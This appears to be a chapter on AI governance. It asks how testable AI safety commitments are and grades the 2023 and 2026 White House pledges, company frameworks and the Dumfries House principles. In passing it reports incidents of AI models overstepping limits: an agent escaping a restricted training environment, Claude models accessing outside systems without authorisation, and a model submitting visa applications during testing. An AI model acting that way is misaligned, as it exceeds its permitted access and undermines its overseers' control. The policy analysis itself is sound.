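# Which AI governance commitments can be tested, and which changed behaviour

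## What makes a commitment testable

An AI governance commitment is a public statement by a company or a government that it will or will not do something about how people build, release or oversee artificial intelligence. These statements have become more common since 2023. AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for finding and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Governments sign declarations, pass laws and draw up national strategies, and standards bodies write codes that organisations may adopt. Only some of these texts are legally binding. They also differ in whether an outsider could show that whoever made the commitment had broken it.

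Two statements from OpenAI show the difference between a commitment that can be tested and one that can't. The company's 2023 Preparedness Framework, as Karnofsky quotes it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), allowed it to release a model only if the model had "a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below". OpenAI scored models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, and "post-mitigation" means after the company has added its safeguards. If OpenAI had released a model with a post-mitigation score of "high", anyone who saw the score could have called it a breach. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control of the future, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people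 AI can get* (2026). That statement expresses a preference and includes no test of control, so a company could build superintelligence, maintain that people were still in control, and still comply with the wording.

Even the 2023 rule had a weak point. OpenAI did the scoring, so a generous score could have hidden a breach.

### Five questions

In the following chapters, every commitment gets one of three grades on each of the same five elements. The threshold is the level of capability, risk or computing power at which a duty begins. The evaluation is the test or assessment used to decide whether a model has reached that level. The trigger is the rule that requires a response, such as added safeguards or a pause, once a model reaches the threshold. An outside check is verification by someone the committing body does not control. Enforcement is a named body's power to impose a consequence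 for a breach.

| Question | Stated | Partly stated | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a threshold? | A level that different evaluators would apply alike | A named danger, with an undefined word such as "severe" at its edge | No level |
| Is there an evaluation? | A specific test, with conditions for running it | A promise to test, with the method left open | No test |
| Is there a trigger? | A specific response that must follow | A menu of responses, or a response "as appropriate" | No response |
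| Is there an outside check? | An independent body with access and the right to report its conclusion | Outside review that the committing body may waive or keep private | The committing body's own word |
| Is there enforcement? | A named body and a consequence it can impose | A consequence with no clear enforcer, or an enforcer with no clear power | Bad publicity at most |

The standard for a stated threshold comes from *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which recommends enough detail for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model. The grades cover only wording, so a commitment could be graded "stated" five times and still address the wrong danger.

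Altman and Brockman's sentence, taken alone, scores "absent" throughout. The proposal around it partly states a threshold, an evaluation and a trigger. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, suggest measuring how well a model predicts text, and would require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passed a limit. But Constantin notes that they did not set a level for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or describe what would happen to a company that ignored the rules.

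Small qualifiers can make an otherwise firm commitment hard to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company frameworks, all below half marks, and found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" applied even to major steps such as pausing development. If a company carries on, outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken its policy or used its discretion. The commitments that sixteen companies made in Seoul in 2024 are similarly loose. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) quotes a duty to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training", and a duty of public transparency that does not apply where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. A company that published nothing could cite this exception,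 and a critic would need to see the withheld material to prove it wrong.

Outside checks raise a similar difficulty about who can see the evidence. In late 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but cannot retrace most of its reasoning.

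### Compute, capability and risk

A threshold must be set on some quantity, and the quantities that are easiest to measure are the least directly tied to the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the main candidates.

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The developer can forecast the number before training starts, and two people with the same records should get the same answer, which is why the measure appeals to lawmakers in the European Union and elsewhere. But the number is a poor guide to danger, because a developer can also raise a model's performance by using more computing power when the model answers questions, and a count of training operations doesn't include that. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats the measure as the best available tool for picking out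 models that deserve scrutiny, but insufficient alone. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also defends it as an imperfect way to identify models in advance, and proposes repairs for gaps that developers could exploit.

Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, such as give useful help to someone making a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for this, and it bears more directly on harm, though harm also depends on how many people would misuse the model, what other resources they have, and how well society can defend itself. The wording of these thresholds is also often incomplete. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the example of a model that can automate attacks on well-defended targets, which doesn't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert. Two honest teams could choose different users and reach opposite conclusions.

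Risk thresholds limit the harm itself, expressed as a likelihood and a severity. Other industries have used them for decades. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI equivalent might cap the increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds ideal in principle but unreliable in practice, because there are few past incidents to learn from and estimates rest heavily on expert judgement. A company that must stop when its estimate exceeds a number also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on capability when deciding whether to proceed.

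Any threshold for added risk also needs a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, contrasts a baseline fixed at a past date with one that moves as other models appear. A fixed baseline is easier to audit but may hold back a careful company while its rivals advance. A moving one permits what the Forum calls "risk creep". If the limit is one percentage point of added risk per model, ten models that each add 0.9 points would together add nine without any of them breaching the limit.

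The Forum also distinguishes the capability that triggers extra scrutiny from the level of risk, after safeguards, at which a company may release the model. Many commitments are much clearer about when scrutiny starts than about when release is acceptable. For example, OpenAI's criterion for release is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so whether a model meets it depends on how "sufficiently" is interpreted.

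### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains if-then commitments, which join a threshold to a response. A developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying development or release if the protections are not ready. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

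His main example begins with a "tripwire", the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To make this more precise, he suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%, and that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model has this ability, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should neither release nor keep the model.

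The attraction is political as well as technical. People who expect the capability next year can sign the same text as people who think it will never arrive, because the sceptics think the commitment will require little of them beyond testing.

Writing down a tripwire is much easier than finding out whether a model has crossed it. The ideal experiment would be to give novices the model and ask them to make a weapon, but nobody can run it. Researchers can set participants harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these are slow and expensive. Most evaluators therefore asked models questions about chemistry and biology, which are much easier than guiding a real project. If a model does badly on these questions, that is good evidence that the danger is remote, but doing well shows little about whether it could guide a real project. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards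 beginning when tests show that the tripwire is near.

An if-then commitment needs a measure for its response as well as for its condition. Stelling and colleagues adopt a scheme that pairs the two. When a measure of danger reaches a set value, a measure of the safeguards' strength must reach its own set value, and development or deployment stops if it cannot. A commitment in this form would be rated "stated" for threshold, evaluation and trigger, but outside checks and enforcement need separate arrangements. Karnofsky expected that the approach would eventually need qualified external auditors and regulation, because voluntary promises would not stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities.

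### A worked example: 46% against a threshold of 50%

In a hypothetical case, a company's policy requires extra safeguards once a model scores 50% on a test of 400 questions. A new model answers 184 correctly, which is 46%.

If the questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of the score is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 400), or about 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 41% to 51%. The score is under the threshold, but it is compatible with a model that would get 50% on the whole pool. If the threshold applies to the score itself, safeguards begin at 200 correct answers. If it applies to the top of the interval, they begin at 181. For any result from 181 to 199, a company that hasn't specified a rule can decide whether the threshold has been met after seeing the score.

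The commitment also needs a rule for retesting. A model that would score 52% on the whole question pool belongs above the 50% threshold, but by chance it will score below 50% on roughly one test in five. If the company may run three tests with fresh questions and report the lowest score, the chance of a result below the threshold rises to nearly one in two.

The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen, not for how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's ability. Karnofsky points out that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it after better prompting, further training or access to tools. If an outside team found prompts that raised this model's score to 53%, a larger test would not have prevented the surprise. A score can also overstate a model's ability if the model has memorised answers from its training data. The policy therefore has to specify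 who does the prompting, with what tools and for how long, and which score counts. Setting the trigger at 40% would settle this case, but it would also burden some models that pose no danger.

### Process and outcome commitments

A process commitment is a promise to carry out a step, whatever the result. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that Anthropic promised in its February 2026 policy to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anyone can check whether the reports come out on time, but a report with little substance would still meet the deadline.

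An outcome commitment is a promise that a result will hold, such as risk staying below a stated level. It addresses what people care about, but an outsider can test it only with an agreed measure of the result. Anthropic formerly described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Without a figure for "acceptable", the company itself judges whether it has kept such a promise. The two forms work best together, when a company must publish the evidence for its claim to have achieved the outcome.

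### Kept, caused and costly

A commitment can be testable without changing behaviour, so there are three questions about behaviour in addition to the five about wording: did the promised action happen, did the commitment cause it, and did the commitment last once keeping it required a sacrifice?

Follow-through is evidence that the promised action took place. Even this is difficult to judge for an if-then promise, because a company whose models never reach the threshold has kept its word without doing anything. Attributable change is evidence that the action would not have happened without the commitment, and it is much harder to find. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that companies with high scores tended to be early signatories. Signing may have changed their conduct, or the companies already doing the work may have been the most willing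 to sign. A comparison with similar companies that made no promise would help, as would records of a decision in which the commitment overrode another plan. Karnofsky cites a statement by Anthropic that several of its teams had to expand hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard. This at least describes a way the commitment could have changed behaviour, although it is the company's own account.

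A commitment is tested most clearly when keeping it would hurt the company's business, but that can also give the company a reason to skew the evaluation. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if it could not put the required protections in place, and dropped that promise in 2026. Williams and Freund report that one reason it gave was that the old policy created an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would bring expensive safeguards or even a halt. Outside judgment of the results therefore matters more when the required response is more drastic. A company that does act against its commercial interests may also have reasons other than its commitment. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", but the pause followed an AI agent's escape from a restricted training environment,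 which might have been reason enough without any earlier promise.

### The case for vague wording

Precise commitments are risky when nobody yet knows what to measure. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that the evaluations then in use might look ill-conceived after a year or two of learning. Staff bound to a poor test will work on passing it, and a company that has promised a particular safeguard may neglect a better one.

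OpenAI's 2026 proposal relies on pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. Loss is a definite number, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models more capable in that later stage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, but he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures.

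These are good reasons to let companies revise a threshold, but weaker reasons to leave it undefined, because a company can commit to an exact rule for a fixed period and explain each change publicly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a dated changelog going back to the first version of September 2023, which lets readers see when a promise changed. Readers also need to know why it changed. Stelling and colleagues observe that without stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment.

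## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

The White House has twice persuaded leading AI companies to sign voluntary safety commitments, first under President Joe Biden in 2023 and again under President Donald Trump in September 2026. Neither text includes a penalty. A group of researchers has scored every company that signed the 2023 pledge. The 2026 pledge is about two months old, and its first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026.

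### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House pledge in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. All sixteen accepted essentially the same eight commitments, which Biden called "real" and "concrete", according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a news report on the first year. The last column of the table shows how many yes-or-no questions the researchers later drew from each commitment.

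| Commitment | What the companies promised | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | To have staff and outsiders probe models for dangers such as help with weapons, hacking and self-replication | 3 |
| 2. Information sharing | To share what they learn about risks with governments and other companies | 4 |
| 3. Model weight security | To protect unreleased weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from outside thieves and disloyal staff | 3 |
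| 4. Third-party reporting | To offer rewards to outsiders who find flaws | 2 |
| 5. Provenance | To develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-made sound and images | 4 |
| 6. Public reporting | To publish models' abilities, limits and safety evaluations | 7 |
| 7. Societal risk research | To study harms such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | To support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and to help educate the public about AI | 3 |

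The commitments applied only to new models above a certain level of power, and the White House changed that level between the first two rounds. The July version covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. A company some way behind the leaders could therefore have kept releasing new models without the commitments applying to any of them. The September version also reached those companies, because it covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version included a way to measure overall power.

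The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but not the voluntary commitments.

### Turning promises into questions

The White House text did not specify what a company would have to do to keep each promise, so Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani set their own criteria in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. For each indicator, they gave a company a one if public documents showed that it had done what the phrase described, and a zero if not. They assessed 16 companies, making 480 judgements in total.

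The seventh commitment shows how much they had to add. In it, the companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and managing AI's risks proactively. The researchers turned this into four questions:

- Does the company empower its trust and safety teams?
- Does it advance AI safety research?
- Does it take steps to advance privacy?
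- Does it take steps to protect children?

The promise to manage risks proactively did not get its own question. The remaining four still needed further rules, because almost any company could claim to "empower" a team. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering a team, which required a company to identify the team publicly and show in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

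Companies could pass the question about children more easily, but the result was harder to interpret. Meta earned the point by working with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child abuse. But Wang and colleagues point out that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. They gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it, because the text didn't specify how to weigh the two. They came to doubt whether commitments this general mean anything.

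Two of the researchers scored all 480 pairs separately and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole group settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call 75.6% substantial agreement, but two people scoring by coin toss would have agreed about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

The researchers used only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They searched for it by hand and with Perplexity, an AI search engine. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer for each company to control its own score through what it discloses.

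### The scores

OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Nine companies scored between 36.7% and 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The published paper gives the overall average as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, while the preprint gives 52%, but these differences don't affect the findings.

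Every question counts equally toward the total, so public reporting, with seven questions, counts more than twice as much as model-weight security, with three. Meta could therefore earn two-thirds of the available points while scoring zero on model-weight security.

Some of the high marks required little effort. Provenance had the highest average, 92.2%, but many companies got full marks because they made no models that produce sound or images and so had nothing to label. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was 83.9%, still higher than for any other commitment. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, information that companies also give customers to sell their products.

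Scores for information sharing fell as the questions became more demanding. All sixteen companies had joined an information-sharing forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the government's US AI Safety Institute. Seven could show that a forum they belonged to shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the Institute direct access to their models.

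Model weight security had the lowest average score, 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of the three points each. Only Anthropic documented a programme for insider threats. The paper's results section wrongly gives the average as 22.9%. With eleven companies at zero and the other five at no more than two points, the average cannot exceed 20.8%.

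The score for third-party reporting was little better, at 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues found this surprising because a company that offers rewards for finding flaws has good reason to advertise the rewards.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it. Only the sixth of the eight commitments included a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score badly on them.

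This matters most for weight security. A company with excellent defences may not want to describe them, because the description could help an attacker. Some of the companies that scored zero also develop few models of their own, so they have fewer weights to guard. The 17% average is therefore good evidence that companies told the public very little about their security, but weak evidence of how secure they were. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could weaken security. But each of the three security points was earned by at least one company, so they think the others could have disclosed more.

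A score of one can also mislead, because the study relied on the companies' own accounts. In 2024, according to Transformer, an OpenAI whistleblower said that the company had squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," the whistleblower said. OpenAI still earned all three points for red-teaming, because the study's rules excluded press reports and leaks.

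Two checkers reached different conclusions about OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find flaws. According to Transformer, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety work, found in 2024 that the programme excluded problems with OpenAI's models, even though the commitments covered them. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for third-party reporting, including one for covering its AI systems. Either OpenAI broadened the programme during the year, or the checkers understood the promise differently. Stein-Perlman thought the promise was worded so loosely that a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies".

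The companies' own claims of success had the same weakness, because the White House text does not settle two disagreements over what counted. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty, but Wang and colleagues withheld the point because the company did not specify that the bounty covered AI. Meta counted its published model documentation as information sharing, while the researchers counted it only as public reporting.

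### Whether signing changed anything

Early signatories scored much higher than late ones. The July 2023 group averaged 69%, the September group averaged 44.6%, and Apple, which signed ten months later, scored 13.3%.

Wang and colleagues lean towards the view that companies already doing the work were quicker to sign. The July group had two more months to publish evidence, but both groups had more than fifteen months, so Wang and colleagues doubt that time explains much of the gap. They suspect that the promises suited the first signatories' businesses better. Inflection was among the first seven to sign, yet it scored 36.7%, less than the average for companies that signed in September. The other six, which were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, took the top six places. One company proves little, but Inflection's low score fits their view, since it suggests that signing early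 did not produce high marks by itself.

The study cannot show what effect the pledge had. It scored each company only once, at the end of 2024, so it has no scores from before July 2023 for comparison. It also covered only companies that signed, which excludes developers such as France's Mistral AI.

Companies made some progress on the pledges, though it is again uncertain whether the pledges caused it. A year after the first signing, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her findings, companies had taken steps on red-teaming and watermarks and had invested in safety research, but had made less progress on information sharing, public reporting and rewards for outsiders. An Amazon executive credited the commitments with laying a foundation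 for the industry's work with governments around the world. But companies also had commercial reasons to test their models, since an embarrassing product is bad for business.

The founding of the Frontier Model Forum is a stronger candidate for a change that the pledge caused. The second commitment included a promise to establish or join a forum for sharing information, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one the same month. The founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, and the White House text both include support for AI that could help with society's greatest challenges, and they give the same three examples in the same order: climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. The overlap suggests that the companies shaped the two projects together, but it doesn't show whether the White House prompted the Forum or the companies promised something they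 already planned to do.

The Forum's membership rules also help explain why its members scored so well. Google lists a "strong commitment to frontier model safety" among the requirements for joining. If the Forum admits only companies with a record of safety work, its members will have high safety scores whether or not membership changes their behaviour.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

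On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Five of the six companies had also signed in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon, which were both in the top six of the 2023 scores, did not sign the new text.

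The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

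1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
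4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.

The pact is hard to test because its signatories write only that they "believe each company *should* implement" the four layers. Connor Martin calls "believe" and "should" unfalsifiable in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He helped negotiate security agreements with companies when he worked at the US Treasury, and says any government lawyer would strike both words from such an agreement. A company that never hired an auditor could still truthfully say that it believed companies should. The word "will" appears only at the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

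Some news coverage made the text sound firmer than it was. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the four layers as things companies "must" do. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", but he announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The September text also had no dates. Its signatories accepted that laws or regulations might eventually follow, but the accord created no new legal requirements.

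Here is how the two White House pledges compare on the five elements of a testable commitment:

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Partly stated: models "more powerful" than existing ones, with no measure of power | Partly stated: "frontier models", a loose term |
| Evaluation | Partly stated: red-teaming in named areas, with the method left open | Partly stated: monitoring in named areas, with the method left open |
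| Trigger | Absent: no test result requires a particular response | Partly stated: companies should fix problems, but how is up to them |
| Outside check | Partly stated: outside red-teamers, but nobody to verify the company's account | Partly stated: an external auditor, with no duty to publish |
| Enforcement | Absent | Absent |

The 2026 text has a slightly better trigger and a more thorough outside check. An auditor who tests whether a company's controls work examines more of the company than a red-teamer who spends a few weeks attacking one model. But the 2023 text included seven kinds of public report, while findings from the layers in the 2026 text go to the board. Martin also considers the 2026 text less detailed overall.

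The government soon told companies to report incidents in which models misbehave, a step that the four layers do not include. The instruction came in October from its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident prompted the task force's first action. The task force warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". Companies may therefore face political pressure that the document they signed does not mention, although such a warning is not a defined penalty.

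### The December deadlines

On 3 December 2026 the six companies and the task force agreed on dates, and the White House published them that evening. The first two columns below follow the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, which lists SpaceX instead of xAI.

| Deadline | Promised step | What outsiders could check | What the wording leaves open |
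|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company identifies a team | The team's size, budget and power to delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company or the auditor confirms the contract | What the auditor may see and publish, and when the audit must end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the roadmap appears on time | How detailed it must be |
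| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes the standards | What counts as "minimum" |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent directors to meet as a committee and check that the company is complying | Whether the company reports a meeting | What follows if the committee finds a failure |

The roadmap is the easiest to check, because the companies promised to announce it. On 1 January anyone will be able to see which companies have published one. The other steps can happen in private, so outsiders will depend on the companies to report them. The companies promised only to "aim" for a board meeting by the end of January, so a company that tried to arrange one and failed would have kept its word.

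Hiring an auditor, which sounds like the most substantial step, requires only a signed contract. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by engaging a firm on 30 December, even if it gave the firm a small task and received the report in 2028. An auditor with less freedom to publish than METR had at Anthropic might also produce a report that only the board reads.

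In the 2023 study, fourteen of the sixteen companies failed to show publicly that their trust and safety teams had adequate resources or real authority. The December promise is only to form an internal team. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on the day the companies signed the accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger, and a deadline for creating a team would not have made executives listen to them. OpenAI had also scored highest on the 2023 commitments. The study covered an earlier period, but the episode is a reminder that a company can document good processes and still have a bad outcome.

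In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but says the repercussions, if any, for companies that miss them are unknown. Stan calls the pledges voluntary.

Even if all six companies met every deadline, that wouldn't show that the accord changed what they did. Anthropic had METR's evaluators working inside the company in October, before anyone had set a date for hiring auditors, though they were studying research speed rather than auditing safety controls, as the accord describes. Better evidence would be a company that had no outside evaluator in September and has one in January, especially if its staff said the deadline was the reason.

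### Precise, targeted and verifiable

Wang and colleagues ended their study with three recommendations for future pledges. Each commitment should set a specific goal and state what evidence would show that a company had met it. It should target particular companies or a particular part of the industry, and the public should be able to verify it. The 2026 accord came about a year after the study was published and follows this advice only in part.

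The September text had reasonably clear goals but no criteria for judging whether a company had reached them. The December list is more precise because it gives dates and turns general beliefs into steps that a company either takes or doesn't. But it leaves most of the same words undefined, including "independent" as a description of auditors. The text would allow a company to choose and pay its own auditor. Companies do this in financial auditing too, but there professional rules and legal liability give the word "independent" some force. The published deadlines don't replace those rules.

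The 2026 accord is better targeted than the 2023 pledges. In 2023 the government asked companies that hardly made models to protect model weights. The 2026 text addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, and five of the six signatories are best known for doing that. The sixth, Nvidia, makes most of its money from chips, and the accord asks nothing of it as a chipmaker. Microsoft and Amazon are not signatories. The White House targeted commitments more carefully in September 2024, when its commitments against image-based sexual abuse gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different kinds of platform. Wang and colleagues cite those commitments as an example of what they recommend.

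Public verification is the accord's weakest point. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg described "multiple layers" of auditing and oversight, from internal risk reviews to outside auditors to boards that review the auditors' reports. Each layer reports to the company or its board. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, listing what they did for each commitment and what they would have done anyway. For this accord, the report would be due by the end of March 2027, but neither the September text nor the December list provides for one. Some companies could produce it easily. Anthropic already had a web page listing what it had done on each of its voluntary commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same. Such a page is still the company's own account, but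 it gives critics specific claims to check.

### Supporters and critics

Most supporters of the accord defend it as a first step. Zuckerberg called it "a start" and something the whole industry could agree to. Basu reported that Amodei, who had been calling for companies to slow frontier development, also signed but stressed that it was only a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks sounded more satisfied, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

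The practical argument for voluntary pledges is speed. Congress had reached an impasse on AI legislation, and Trump opposed new federal rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the technology had made the principles in an earlier congressional report obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball. Defenders of the 2023 commitments told Transformer that voluntary pledges are faster and more flexible than laws and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. The December deadlines give this argument some support, because the companies signed a text without dates in September and the task force had obtained dates from all of them within ten weeks.

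Martin's main objection in the Council on Foreign Relations article is that the accord doesn't change companies' financial incentives. Companies have grown by making their best models more capable, and work on making models obedient and understandable competes for the same staff, money and computing power. He argues that a company will shift resources towards safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on capability. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, which leaves little room for spending that brings no return. Martin's old office had to ensure that its agreements were effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. He thinks the accord contains promising ideas but leaves others to create those conditions.

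Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. Chris Painter of METR took a milder position in 2024, telling Transformer that voluntary testing could not suffice forever and that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary. State laws such as California's already offer an enforceable alternative to a federal pledge.

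The record of the 2023 pledge favours the critics on this point, though not decisively. Companies scored well on promises that were easy to keep or helped them sell a product. They scored badly on securing model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which can cost money or bring bad news. Some companies may have scored low because they did not publish what they had done, but a second pledge that does not require them to publish will leave the same doubt.

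### The Dumfries House Principles

In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed a separate set of ten principles in Britain. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III had called two months earlier at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences on UK–US relations, drafted the text. According to LaCasse, the signatories undertake to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", to keep humans in control, and to respect fairness, human dignity and the environment. The principles are broader than the White House accord, which Microsoft did not sign, but much harder to test. Those that LaCasse describes are aims, with no threshold, evaluation, trigger, outside check or enforcement, and he reports that it is unclear whether they bind anyone. The White House accord set a 31 December deadline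 for publishing a roadmap, so it would be clear if a company broke that promise.

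## The Seoul commitments and twelve company safety frameworks

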